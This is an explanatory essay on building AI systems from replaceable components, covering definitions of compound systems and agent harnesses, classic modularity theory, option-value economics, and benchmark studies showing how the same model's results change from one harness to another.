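# Building AI systems from interchangeable parts: effects on development speed, reliability and oversight

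## What makes an AI system modular

An AI system is modular if people can replace its parts one at a time. Many AI products are built this way. A chat or coding assistant contains a large language model, which is a network trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text, surrounded by ordinary software that looks up documents, runs calculations, checks results and determines what happens next. In principle, an engineer can replace any of these parts, for example by switching to a cheaper model or a different search index. Most of the claimed benefits of modular design depend on how well this works in practice, which depends on what it means for two parts to be interchangeable.

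### Where a model ends and a system begins

A *model* is a network that turns an input into an output using parameters learned in training. A *component* is any part of an AI system that can be replaced separately. It can be a model, a search tool or a program that checks answers. An *interface* is what one component may assume about another, including the form and meaning of the data that pass between them. *Coupling* is the degree to which changing one component forces changes in others or alters their behaviour.

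*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group, defines a *compound AI system* as one that handles AI tasks with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers (which find documents and place them in the model's input) or external tools. It distinguishes such a system from a model, which is just a statistical model. The definition is broad enough to cover AlphaCode 2, a Google system that generates up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem and then filters them. It also covers a test run in which Google's Gemini answered each question 32 times and extra program logic chose the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed.

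Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown, set stricter conditions. They require each component to take in or give out data of a different form from the system as a whole. They also require that any processing of the data outside the models was not learned in training. The training condition decides most cases. A transformer, the usual design for language models, counts as one model despite its many internal parts, because a single training process sets all the weights that join them and no intermediate output goes to a separately trained part. Adding a template that rewrites a user's question before the model receives it is enough to make a compound system. The condition about form is less convincing. Taken literally, it would exclude the 32-answer vote, where model and system both turn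 a question into an answer, yet Schiestle and Imbrie include the aggregation of repeated calls among their examples.

Mixture-of-experts models illustrate the boundary between a model and a compound system. They contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that activates only some of them for a given input. After OpenAI released GPT-4, observers argued over whether it was one model or a system of eight. According to Schiestle and Imbrie, the answer depends on the gate. If the gate and experts are trained together, they form a single model, even though only part of it is active for a given input. GPT-4 could therefore have eight experts and still be one model. If a separate gating network chooses among eight separately trained models, the whole is a compound system. The difference matters to anyone who wants to replace an expert, because experts trained together may not work with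 a new one. The boundary also shifts over time, as developers train models to do what separate components did in earlier systems.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when other components are added. A user interface is enough. The European Commission adds that "AI agent" has no legal definition, but that an agent will typically count as an AI system because it usually has some interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) discusses a case in which a company relied on a similar distinction. When regulators accused the facial-recognition company Clearview AI of violating privacy rights, it replied that its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from its database of face data. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because privacy laws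 differ.

### A shop that answers questions

Suppose an online shop uses a system of six components to answer customers. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks whether it is too late to return it.

| Component | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Query router | the customer's message | a label (general question, refund, technical fault) and a confidence value |
| Retriever | the message and the label | the best-matching passages from the shop's help pages |
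| Language model | the message, the passages, a list of tools, any tool results | a draft answer, or a request to use a tool |
| Tool executor | the name of a tool and its arguments, such as an order number | the result, such as a delivery date, or an error |
| Answer checker | the draft, the passages, the tool results | pass, or fail with a reason |
| Orchestrator | the output of each component above | the next component's input and, at the end, the reply |

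The router labels the message "refund". The retriever returns a passage about a 30-day limit, the language model requests the order record, and the tool executor returns a delivery date of twelve days ago. The model drafts a reply approving the refund, and the checker compares the draft with the date and the passage. The orchestrator then either sends the reply or returns the draft with the problem the checker found.

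These roles are common. In its advice to engineers, the AI company Anthropic illustrates routing with almost the same example, in which general questions, refund requests and technical support go to different processes, prompts and tools. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) lists the router, the retriever, the tool executor and the checker (which it calls a "verifier") among eight recurring patterns. It also lists a guardrail, which filters inputs or outputs to enforce safety rules whatever model does the task.

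The orchestrator can be ordinary code that runs the steps in a fixed order, or a model can choose each next step. If a model chooses, the system is an *agent*, which is a model in a harness that takes repeated actions toward a task. The *harness*, or scaffold, is everything around the model in an agent, including prompts, tools, the management of context (what goes into the model's limited input) and the rules for retrying and stopping. *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the popularity of the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series that an engineer named Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain early that year. Because people also use "harness" for a whole product or for the software that runs a benchmark, Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposed a test with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that act on an environment; active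 selection of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. A fixed pipeline doesn't meet the first condition, so the shop's system with hard-coded steps is a compound AI system but not an agent. It becomes an agent when the shop lets the language model choose whether to search again, look up an order or stop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), however, treats even a single model call as a limiting case of an agent. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

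### Inside the weights, around the model, between agents

Engineers can exchange parts of the shop's system at three depths, and the interface is of a different kind at each.

Inside the model's weights, the parts are pieces of network. Schiestle and Imbrie describe control vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that researchers associate with a concept such as honesty. Researchers can add or subtract these vectors while the model runs, so the shop could put one into its language model and later take it out. The interface consists of long lists of numbers. Training determines what the numbers mean, and nobody can tell by reading them whether a new part fits.

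A system built around a single model has the parts listed in the table. The parts send each other text and structured data, which people can inspect. Developers can replace the retriever or the checker without changing the language model's weights, and they can replace the language model with another that accepts the same inputs.

In a system of several agents, the replaceable unit is a whole model with its harness. The shop might pass refund cases to an agent that a payments company runs and technical faults to one that the manufacturer runs. These agents coordinate through message protocols or shared records, and much of each message is in plain language. Nearly any agent can accept the sentence "please settle this refund", but it may or may not take "settle" to include paying out money without asking anyone, and no message format can guarantee which interpretation it uses.

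### Near-decomposability and information hiding

Two ideas from the 1960s and 1970s explain when a division into parts is worth having. In *The architecture of complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why complex systems in nature and society so often consist of subsystems within subsystems, and he called the property that makes them tractable *near-decomposability*. He illustrated it with a perfectly insulated building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The rate of heat flow between two cubicles, per degree of temperature difference, is large if they are neighbours in the same room, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they share no wall. In a matrix of these rates, ordered room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is close to zero. Each room reaches an even temperature after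 a few hours, but the whole building takes days. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough.

The retriever in the shop's system looks like one of Simon's rooms. How it splits help pages into passages, how it encodes them and the index it searches all depend closely on one another, while the language model receives only the passages it returns. If the links between components are weak in Simon's sense, an engineer can spend a week changing the retriever's internals and need to monitor only the overall quality of its passages. Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, thought this hope a little optimistic because the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict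 in any general way.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) dealt with what a designer can do to make a system nearly decomposable. He compared two ways of dividing a small program that prints an alphabetical index of lines of text, with each line rotated so that every word comes first once. The conventional division follows the steps of processing: one module reads the lines, another rotates them, another sorts them and another prints them. All of them rely on the same layout of the data in memory. In his alternative, only one module depends on the layout, and the others get characters from it by line, word and position. Changing how the characters are stored then requires changes to every module in the conventional program, but to only one in the alternative. The two versions could be identical when running, but they differ in how much people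 have to know to change them.

Under Parnas's criterion, *information hiding*, the designer lists the difficult decisions and those likely to change, then designs each module to hide one of them. Parnas faulted his own design because it specified an output order for the rotating module that nobody needed, which ruled out some reasonable ways of building it. He also held that starting from a flowchart is almost always a mistake.

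By that standard, the shop's six components look questionable because they follow the steps of a flowchart. If the 30-day limit appears in the help pages, the language model's prompt and the checker's rules, changing it to 14 days means editing all three, even though each component is replaceable. An engineer who misses the checker's rules will have a system that rejects correct answers. Parnas's remedy would be to keep the limit in one place and have the other components read it from there. The same applies to the format a particular vendor's model uses for tool requests, which is also likely to change.

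### Plugging in and keeping its meaning

Information hiding requires that a designer can write down everything one part may assume about another. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, first presented at a workshop in 1986, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) argued that this fails once a system reasons under uncertainty. They studied expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules of the form "if A then B". Supporters called such rules modular because one could add or delete a rule without touching the rest. Heckerman and Horvitz separated this into two claims. *Syntactic modularity* means that the system still runs after the change and no other rule needs rewriting. *Semantic modularity* means that the other rules remain as valid as they were. Both hold in deductive logic. For example, the rule that parallel lines do not intersect stays valid whatever other rules are added.

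Rules under uncertainty carry a number. In MYCIN, an early medical expert system, a certainty factor CF(*H*, *E*) between −1 and 1 gives the change in belief in a hypothesis *H* when evidence *E* arrives. Semantic modularity then requires

CF(*H*, *E*, *e*) = CF(*H*, *E*, ∅),

meaning that the evidence must shift belief by the same amount whatever else, *e*, one already knows. Heckerman and Horvitz tested this with urns. Someone holds one of three urns, equally likely at the start: a mixed urn with as many white balls as black, an all-white urn and an all-black urn. The person draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. A black ball on the first draw leaves belief in the mixed urn where it was, because black is as likely from the mixed urn as from the other two taken together; its certainty factor is 0. A black ball after a white one proves that the urn is the mixed one, and the factor is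 1. The rule "if black, then mixed urn" has no fixed strength.

When several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, the equation holds only if they are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With more than two rival hypotheses, that condition almost always fails, because "false" then covers a mixture of alternatives and each new piece of evidence changes the mixture. Problems also arise when one piece of evidence bears on several hypotheses. For example, a burglar alarm suggests a burglary until the radio reports an earthquake that could have set it off. They therefore conclude that semantic modularity rarely holds under uncertainty, though syntactic modularity does.

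Replacing the language model in the shop's system can cause both kinds of failure. If the new model writes tool requests in another format, the tool executor returns errors and an engineer notices this syntactic failure within minutes. Gravara and colleagues warn that models for the same task often differ in their output formats, so a swap can break later steps. The other kind of failure can occur even when every format matches. The old model answered largely from memory, and the checker compares drafts with the retrieved passages, so a "pass" meant that two partly independent sources agreed. Suppose the new model copies from the passages instead. If the retriever returns an outdated returns policy, the draft repeats it and the checker passes it. A "pass" looks the same in the log but is now much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

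The theorem is about certainty factors and applies to language models only by analogy, but measurements on a system similar to the shop's give the analogy some support. Gravara and colleagues built a question-answering system in which a retriever fetches *k* passages and a router then sends each question to a small local model or a larger commercial one. When the confidence threshold for using the local model was 0.9, five passages were enough. At 0.3, only the hardest questions went to the larger model. These benefited from more context, and the best *k* rose to 15. Retrieval added 6.3 points to the accuracy score (F1) at a threshold of 0.6, but only 2.3 at 0.9 and 1.9 at 0.3. This is one system on one benchmark, but it shows an *interaction effect*, a part of the result that comes from the combination of components and can't be attributed to either alone.

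Heckerman and Horvitz proposed a weaker form of modularity, based on diagrams in which arrows run from each proposition to those it directly influences. After adding a proposition, an expert redraws the arrows where necessary and reassesses only the propositions whose incoming arrows have changed. If the shop adds a translator for foreign-language messages, the router, the retriever and the language model need to be reassessed, but the order lookup can stay as it is.

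This saving requires a full account of how each component behaves under every combination of inputs, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of incoming arrows. An expert can write out that account as a table for a yes-or-no proposition with two incoming arrows, but nobody can do so for a language model that takes in messages, passages and tool results. The shop instead has a record of how the model did with the passages that the old retriever happened to supply.

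## How replaceable parts can speed development, and what they cost

Engineers replace components mostly because they expect the system to improve faster that way, even though they rarely know how a new component will behave in every combination with the old ones. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give three purposes for dividing a design into modules: making complexity manageable, letting people work in parallel and allowing for an uncertain future.

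### Three routes to speed

Engineers can finish a project sooner by working on its parts in parallel. One engineer at the online shop can rebuild the retriever while another improves the answer checker, as long as both keep to the agreed interfaces. The project then takes as long as its slowest part, plus the time to fit the parts together.

Reuse removes some work altogether. The shop doesn't need to train a language model or write a search engine, because it can get both from suppliers who spread the cost over many customers. Zaharia and colleagues mention LangChain and LlamaIndex, two libraries of ready-made components.

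The third route is to replace one part and leave the rest alone. Zaharia and colleagues argue that changing the design of a system is often much faster than waiting for a new model to finish training. In their invented example, the best model solves 30% of the problems in a programming contest, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that asks the existing model for many solutions and tests each one might reach 80%. They cite AlphaCode, Google's earlier contest system, as a sign that such gains are possible, but they don't measure how long either route takes. The example also favours systems because a program can be run to see if it works. The shop has no equally easy way to test whether a reply about a cracked kettle is right.

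In the same post, Zaharia and colleagues note that components often work best when developers tune them to each other, so that the language model writes queries that suit the retriever and the retriever favours passages that suit the model. This tuning improves the system, but developers may lose part of the improvement when they replace either component.

### What the option to replace is worth

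In finance, an option is a right to do something later without any duty to do it. A replaceable part gives its owner a similar right, and its *option value* is what it is worth to be able to replace the part later if something better appears. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, argue that design work has this character when its results are uncertain beforehand, designers can rank them afterwards, and nobody has to use a result that turns out badly. The value then depends on the best of several attempts instead of the average one. For *k* attempts it involves the function

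*Q*(*k*) = E[max(0, *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ)],

where E means the expected value and each *X* is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The zero stands for the existing part, which the designer keeps if every attempt is worse. *Q*(1) is about 0.399, *Q*(2) about 0.681 and *Q*(3) about 0.888, so each further attempt adds less than the one before.

The net value of one module is then

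*V* = *σQ*(*k*) − *ck* − *Z*.

Here *σ* is the module's technical potential, meaning how widely the results of a redesign could vary, and *c* is the cost of one attempt. *Z* is the cost of testing the new module in place and adjusting whatever depends on it. If *σ* is 1 and an attempt costs 0.25, a second attempt is worth making because it adds 0.28, but a third is not because it adds only 0.21. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) names the same three influences on net value and calls the last one the module's "visibility" to other modules. It estimates a whole system's value by adding up its modules' net values and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture.

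In the shop's system, the language model probably has the greatest technical potential, since vendors keep releasing better ones. It is also highly visible in Clark and Baldwin's sense, because the prompts, the tool formats and the checker's rules have all been adjusted to its behavior. The component most worth replacing therefore also takes a lot of work to test in place. The order lookup is easy to replace, but a better one would add little.

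A worked example shows why division can pay. Suppose that the possible results of redesigning a whole system have a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. One attempt at the undivided system is worth *Q*(1), or 0.40. Now divide the system into *m* equal and independent modules. The variances of independent parts add up, so each module has a variance of 1/*m* and a spread of 1/√*m*. One attempt at every module is worth

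*m* × 0.40/√*m* = 0.40√*m*.

With four modules this comes to 0.80, twice the value of the undivided design. If the work in each attempt is proportional to the size of what is being redesigned, four small attempts take no more work than one large one. The gain comes entirely from being able to accept or reject each module's redesign separately. Suppose a redesign improves the router and the retriever but makes the checker worse. The owner of an undivided system has to accept or reject all of it, while the owner of a modular one can keep the two improvements and the old checker. Matching 0.80 with the undivided system would take between two and three complete redesigns.

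### When module values don't add up

This result depends on the assumption that the modules' values add up, so that a better retriever adds the same value whichever language model reads its passages. But in Gravara and colleagues' question-answering system, the benefit of retrieval changed with the router's setting.

The modules' results must also vary independently. If the shop uses one vendor's model for routing, writing and checking, a new version may improve or worsen all three together. In the extreme case, where the results of four modules always rise and fall together, each has a spread of 1/4 and the four options are worth 4 × 0.10 = 0.40, the same as without division.

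The cost of writing the rules that make modules work together reduces the gain further. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) extends the model to values that change over time and subtracts this cost, which is zero for an undivided design and usually rises with the number of modules. In this version, the owner can switch to the modular design only when every new module is ready, so one late module delays the others.

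Suppose that testing each module in place costs 0.10 in the worked example. The undivided design is then worth 0.30, four modules are worth 0.40, and sixteen are worth nothing because testing costs as much as the options add. The advantage of four modules over one falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and writing the interfaces could easily cost more than that. If the shop also has to test combinations of modules, testing costs grow even faster.

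Designers must also be able to tell which attempt was best. Small improvements are hard to see because AI systems give different results when run twice on the same tasks. Liu and Han (2026) estimated in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that comparing two coding harnesses on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen percentage points only about half the time.

It is possible to add measurement error to the worked example. Suppose the error in every test has a spread of 1, as large as the spread of results for the whole system, and the designer adopts whatever scores better than the old part. The value of one attempt at each of *m* modules becomes

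0.40/√(1/*m* + 1).

An undivided design is now worth 0.28, and a design with four modules is worth 0.36. Dividing the system further never raises the total above 0.40, because the real improvements in each module get smaller while the error stays the same size. A team that can't measure its components accurately therefore benefits much less from being able to replace them.

### Evidence from fifteen years of one program

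Researchers can study ordinary software to check whether loosely coupled parts are easier to change. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007), in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, followed a commercial program through six major versions over 15 years, as it grew from 156 source files to 2,756. They recorded which files called functions in which others, directly or through a chain of intermediate files. They then compared tightly coupled files, which were linked in this way to a large share of the program, with files that had few such links.

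Tightly coupled files were more likely to survive from one version to the next. Of the 189 files in the second version that were tightly coupled in both directions, 148 were still there in the third, compared with only one of the 24 loosely coupled files. Tightly coupled files were also more likely to acquire new links to other old files, which MacCormack and colleagues took as a sign of unplanned maintenance. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of this in the last version at 51.7% for a tightly coupled file and 1.6% for a loosely coupled one. The files that developers added in each version generally had fewer links than the files already there, which suggests that tightly coupled files are harder to add.

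Tightly coupled files may also last because they do essential work. MacCormack and colleagues reply that designers would then have more reason to replace them with improved versions. That is plausible, but the data can't show whether the files last because they are hard to replace or because they are important. The evidence also comes from one program and one kind of link, although MacCormack and colleagues report similar results from other software. None of the three measures tracks time, so the evidence supports the claim that modular products improve faster less directly than it supports the claim that coupling makes parts harder to exchange.

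### Deploying before a better model arrives

For a firm that buys AI, the option to replace a model affects when to deploy at all. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy a system now, run a limited pilot or wait. A single number, *m*₀, stands for how capable and cheap the best available AI is today, and *M* is its uncertain value in the next period. A firm that deploys now will later work with AI of quality

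*m*₀ + *ρ*(*M* − *m*₀),

where *ρ* is the share of the later improvement that its system can capture without paying the cost of deployment again. Tewari treats *ρ* as a measure of modularity. If *ρ* is 0, the firm is stuck with today's quality, and if it is 1, the firm gets the whole improvement.

In one of Tewari's examples, *m*₀ is 1 and the expected value of *M* is 1.8. Deployment costs 2 and earns 0.8 in the first period. In the second period it earns 0.95 times the quality the firm can use, after discounting. With *ρ* at 0.2, that quality is 1.16 and deploying now loses 0.098. With *ρ* at 0.8, it is 1.64 and deploying now gains 0.358. A pilot is worth 0.117 in both cases, because the firm learns something useful and can still buy the better AI later. Waiting is worth 0.014. So the firm should run a pilot if its system would be rigid and deploy now if it would be modular. By Tewari's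 formula, piloting and deploying are equally good when *ρ* is about 0.48.

Faster expected progress in AI can raise this threshold and so give a firm a reason to put off full deployment. If the expected value of *M* is 2.4, the firm needs a *ρ* of about 0.73 before full deployment is better than the pilot, because it has more to lose from being tied to an old system.

Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, and they are not estimates from real firms. He works at an investment firm that focuses on AI, and he discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject. He also leaves the cost of modularity out of the model, though he acknowledges that it can add cost, delay and complexity. In the example with *ρ* at 0.8, deployment beats the pilot by 0.24, so a firm that had to spend more than that on a modular architecture should choose the pilot. The model also takes *ρ* as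 given. Its value depends on how much of a new AI model's improvement remains when the firm combines it with old prompts, tools and checks.

### Dividing too finely

Unless division has drawbacks, the square-root rule favours ever finer division. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) simulated what happens when designers choose the wrong number of modules. Each simulated firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, grouped into five true modules of six, with many links inside each module and few between them. Each decision's contribution depends on the decisions linked to it, and a firm's performance is the average of the 30 contributions.

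The firms don't know this structure. Each firm divides its decisions into equal-sized groups, and in every period each group tries changing one decision. The group keeps the change if its performance improves, regardless of the effect on the other groups.

Firms with five groups reached performance of 0.680 after 100 periods. Firms that left the problem undivided had reached 0.663 by then and slowly improved to 0.685 by period 1,000. In firms with 30 groups, one for each decision, performance fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and hardly improved after period 10. Their groups kept making changes that looked good locally but damaged the work of other groups, which then responded with changes of their own.

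The exact position of the boundaries mattered less. Firms that divided 30 decisions into six groups of five split every true module, yet they did about as well as firms with the right division. Firms with ten or more groups did significantly worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure of the true structure should lean towards fewer, larger modules.

The exception was when simulated firms improved only by copying whole modules from one another. Too many modules then did less harm than too few, because copying a large module brings in more unsuitable decisions along with good ones. A developer who only assembles ready-made components is in a similar position. But most developers also adjust prompts and settings, and when the simulated firms combined copying with changes of their own, those with 15 or 30 modules again did badly, improving only a little on their starting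 point.

Ethiraj and Levinthal's real-world example is Intel's Itanium processor. Up to 500 engineers and other specialists worked on it in separate groups, each responsible for one piece. When managers first put the pieces together in 1996, the chip was too large to manufacture economically. Later, engineers sped up the slowest signals with small design changes, many of which forced people working on other modules to redo their work. Testing and integration used up some of the time the groups had saved by working in parallel.

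The simulation's result depends on each group judging a change by its own score, which can also happen in an AI system. If the shop rewards its retriever team for finding every relevant passage, its retriever may return so many that the language model overlooks the one that matters. Testing every change on the final answers would catch this, but the teams would have to share a test and sometimes wait for each other. Zaharia and colleagues describe a tool, DSPy, that automates part of this work by adjusting the prompts and examples of all the modules to improve a single score for the whole system.

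### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Coding agents, which find and fix faults in software, show how quickly developers can replace one part of an AI system. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the five open-source harnesses studied for such agents averaged between 10 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code and 0.6 for GitHub's command-line tool.

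These counts exaggerate the difference in the amount of work. VS Code's developers merged about 48 changes a day, more than any of the harness projects, but they put about 421 changes into each release, while the harness projects put in 7 to 14.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness from the Chinese company Alibaba, to find out whether frequent releases brought better results. They used the same model throughout and gave each release two attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in software projects. The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5% and varied between 23% and 39%, with no statistically significant trend (the rank correlation with release order was 0.208, *p* = 0.231). One of the earliest releases had the highest score.

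The cost did change. Vendors usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The first nine releases used an average of about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, an increase of just over 70% that the paper's abstract describes as "nearly double". Later releases began with about 8% more text, mainly longer instructions and tool descriptions, and took 18% more turns. These increases compound because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn.

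One release raised token use by 52% in a single day while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results reach the model. Both changes passed the project's automated tests, which checked whether the software ran correctly but didn't measure the agent's task performance or token use. Across the 35 releases, changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model were the most likely to accompany worse results. Changes to security and to support for extensions were fairly safe. This fits Clark and Baldwin's point about visibility, because the riskier parts determine what the model receives.

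The study doesn't prove that the harness failed to improve. With 50 tasks and two attempts, it could easily miss a real gain of a few points, and about 12% of the pairs of identical attempts ended with one success and one failure. The ten-minute limit on each task may have disadvantaged later releases that took more turns. Some of the developers' work, such as translating the interface, was unrelated to fixing faults. Releases with a larger share of new features also tended to solve more tasks. Liu and Han found that a harness's effect depends on the model it is paired with, so the same releases might have helped another model.

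Even so, it shows why the number of releases is a poor measure of progress. In the option model, a new part has value because the owner can reject it and keep the old one. A user who accepts every release without comparing it with the last gives up that choice, and in the worked example the expected gain from one attempt falls from 0.40 to zero. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that most coding agents update automatically or press their users to upgrade.

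None of these works compares the time taken to build the same AI product from replaceable parts and as a single piece. The direct measurements of development time cover smaller steps. MacCormack and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Cataldo and others, which found that the time needed to complete a requested software change depended on how well communication within the team matched the links between components. They also cite Barry and others, who followed 23 applications over 20 years and found that greater use of standard components was associated with fewer and smaller changes later, though the study measured the amount of change, not its speed.

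Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that in four of the five coding harnesses, the median proposed change went through review in about four hours or less. The median for VS Code, which has much less frequent releases, was under an hour. OpenCode, the harness with the most releases, resolved its median issue in 0.82 days, but that figure excludes the 46% of issues that were still open.

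## What happens when one part is exchanged

Switching to a better part improves a modular system only if the part is still better in that system. Vendors usually test a language model in one system, and buyers then use it in another. Most of the evidence on how well test results carry over comes from agents, because researchers can pair many models with many harnesses and count the tasks each pair solves.

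### Four effects in one score

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the score of a single run into an overall average and four effects:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction effect + rerun variation.

The average covers every pairing of model and harness in the comparison. A model effect is the difference between one model's mean score over all harnesses and that average, and a harness effect is the difference between one harness's mean score over all models and the same average. The interaction effect is what remains of a pairing's mean score after subtracting the average and both of these effects. A *rerun* tests the same system on the same tasks again with nothing changed, and its score usually differs a little from the first. Rerun variation is the difference between a single run's score and its pairing's mean.

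Suppose a buyer compares two models in the same harness. The harness effect raises or lowers both scores equally, so it disappears when the buyer subtracts one from the other. Apart from rerun variation, this leaves

difference in scores = difference in model effects + difference in interaction effects.

If the interaction effects are zero, the better model is better by the same amount in every harness, and the buyer can rely on a leaderboard that used a different harness. If they are large, the ranking can reverse. Interchangeable models therefore require a small interaction effect, but the harness effect can be large. For example, a harness that adds ten points to every model makes the models no harder to exchange. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that a ranking describes the models themselves only if the interaction is small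 compared with the differences between the models.

Wang and colleagues measured all four effects on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient histories. They ran five models in five harnesses, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and reruns for 18%. The harness mattered most for finding facts in patient histories, where its own effect and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40% of the variation. No harness was best for every model.

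Many of the differences between harnesses came from how often they produced an answer, rather than how good the answers were. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that all five harnesses answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

### Sixty-six configurations

Li and colleagues made a broader comparison in October 2026, with newer models and 66 configurations. They paired five models with four harnesses that accept models from any vendor, and ran every pair on three benchmarks: TUA-Bench (general work on a computer's command line), ALE-CLI (professional tasks) and 63 difficult tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. They added two vendors' own harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each with its vendor's model. On Terminal-Bench 4, the pairs solved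 these numbers of tasks:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

In the OpenHands harness, Claude solved 5 more tasks than GPT, a lead of 7.9 percentage points. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 fewer and was 30.2 points behind. Changing the harness therefore shifted the gap by 38 points.

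The interaction between model and harness had a larger effect than either the model or the harness alone. The four combinations solved 31 tasks on average. GPT's mean was 3.5 tasks above that and Claude's was 3.5 below, while OpenHands's was 2.5 above and PI's was 2.5 below. From these effects alone, Claude should have solved 30 tasks in OpenHands (31 − 3.5 + 2.5), but it solved 36, so the interaction effect is 6 tasks.

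Across the whole table, differences between models account for about 88% of the variation and differences between harnesses for less than 2%. The remaining 10% combines the interaction between model and harness with variation between reruns, which nobody can separate because Li and colleagues counted only one run per task. The model's share is large mainly because two of the five models solved few tasks in any harness. None of the four harnesses was much better than the others for all models, which is why the harness's share is small.

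With one run per task, Claude's lead over GPT of 36 to 31 in OpenHands could be luck, but chance is a poor explanation for GPT's lead of 38 to 19 in PI. Only tasks that one model solved and the other failed help to separate them. The evidence for Claude's lead is strongest if GPT solved nothing that Claude failed, which would leave five tasks that all favour Claude. Even then, five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. The evidence for GPT's lead is weakest if the models solved no task in common, which would leave 57 tasks split 38 to 19. Even then, coin tosses would produce such an uneven split less than 2% of the time.

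The best harness for a model also changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models. The exception was Kimi, which did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. The vendor's own harness wasn't always the best choice. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks but solved five more tasks in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4, and GPT never did best in Codex. Cost also varied by harness. GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved five fewer tasks.

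### Whether a failure reaches the model

To find out why the pairings differed, Li and colleagues read logs of the same model attempting the same task in different harnesses. In one set of ten pairs of runs, they found 192 failures the model could have acted on. The model itself began the response to 180 of them, and when it diagnosed the problem or patched the code, it usually succeeded. The outcome depended more on whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use.

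One cause was a missing timeout, a limit after which a harness stops a command and reports that it took too long. PI sets no such limit by default. In one task, Kimi had to move text in an image, and it started an image editor without telling it to close afterwards. In PI the command never returned, so Kimi received nothing more until the 40-minute deadline ended the run. In openJiuwen Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what was wrong and completed the task, partly by luck, because the editor had saved the image before it hung. Across two benchmarks, 34 runs in PI ended in a command that never returned. GPT is less exposed because it sets its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI.

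Malformed tool calls caused a different problem in OpenHands, which ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. OpenHands ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 earned any score. In one task, OpenHands ended the run after Kimi had designed a solution but before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

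Some runs were also interrupted because a response reached the maximum length. When this happens, PI ends the run, while OpenJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. Of the 100 runs OpenJiuwen resumed this way, 48 scored above zero.

The faulty edit request is a syntactic failure in Heckerman and Horvitz's sense, because the tool can't accept it. The missing timeout is closer to a semantic failure. PI accepts commands from Kimi and GPT equally well, but it works reliably only with a model that sets time limits on its own commands, and the command format doesn't specify that requirement.

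Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they hid an agent's tools behind a search function to shorten the model's input. After finding a tool, the model had to call it through a second, general-purpose tool, but models often called it directly by name and got an error. One model made this mistake in 95 of 96 runs on the calculation tasks. It used three times as many tokens as before and did no better.

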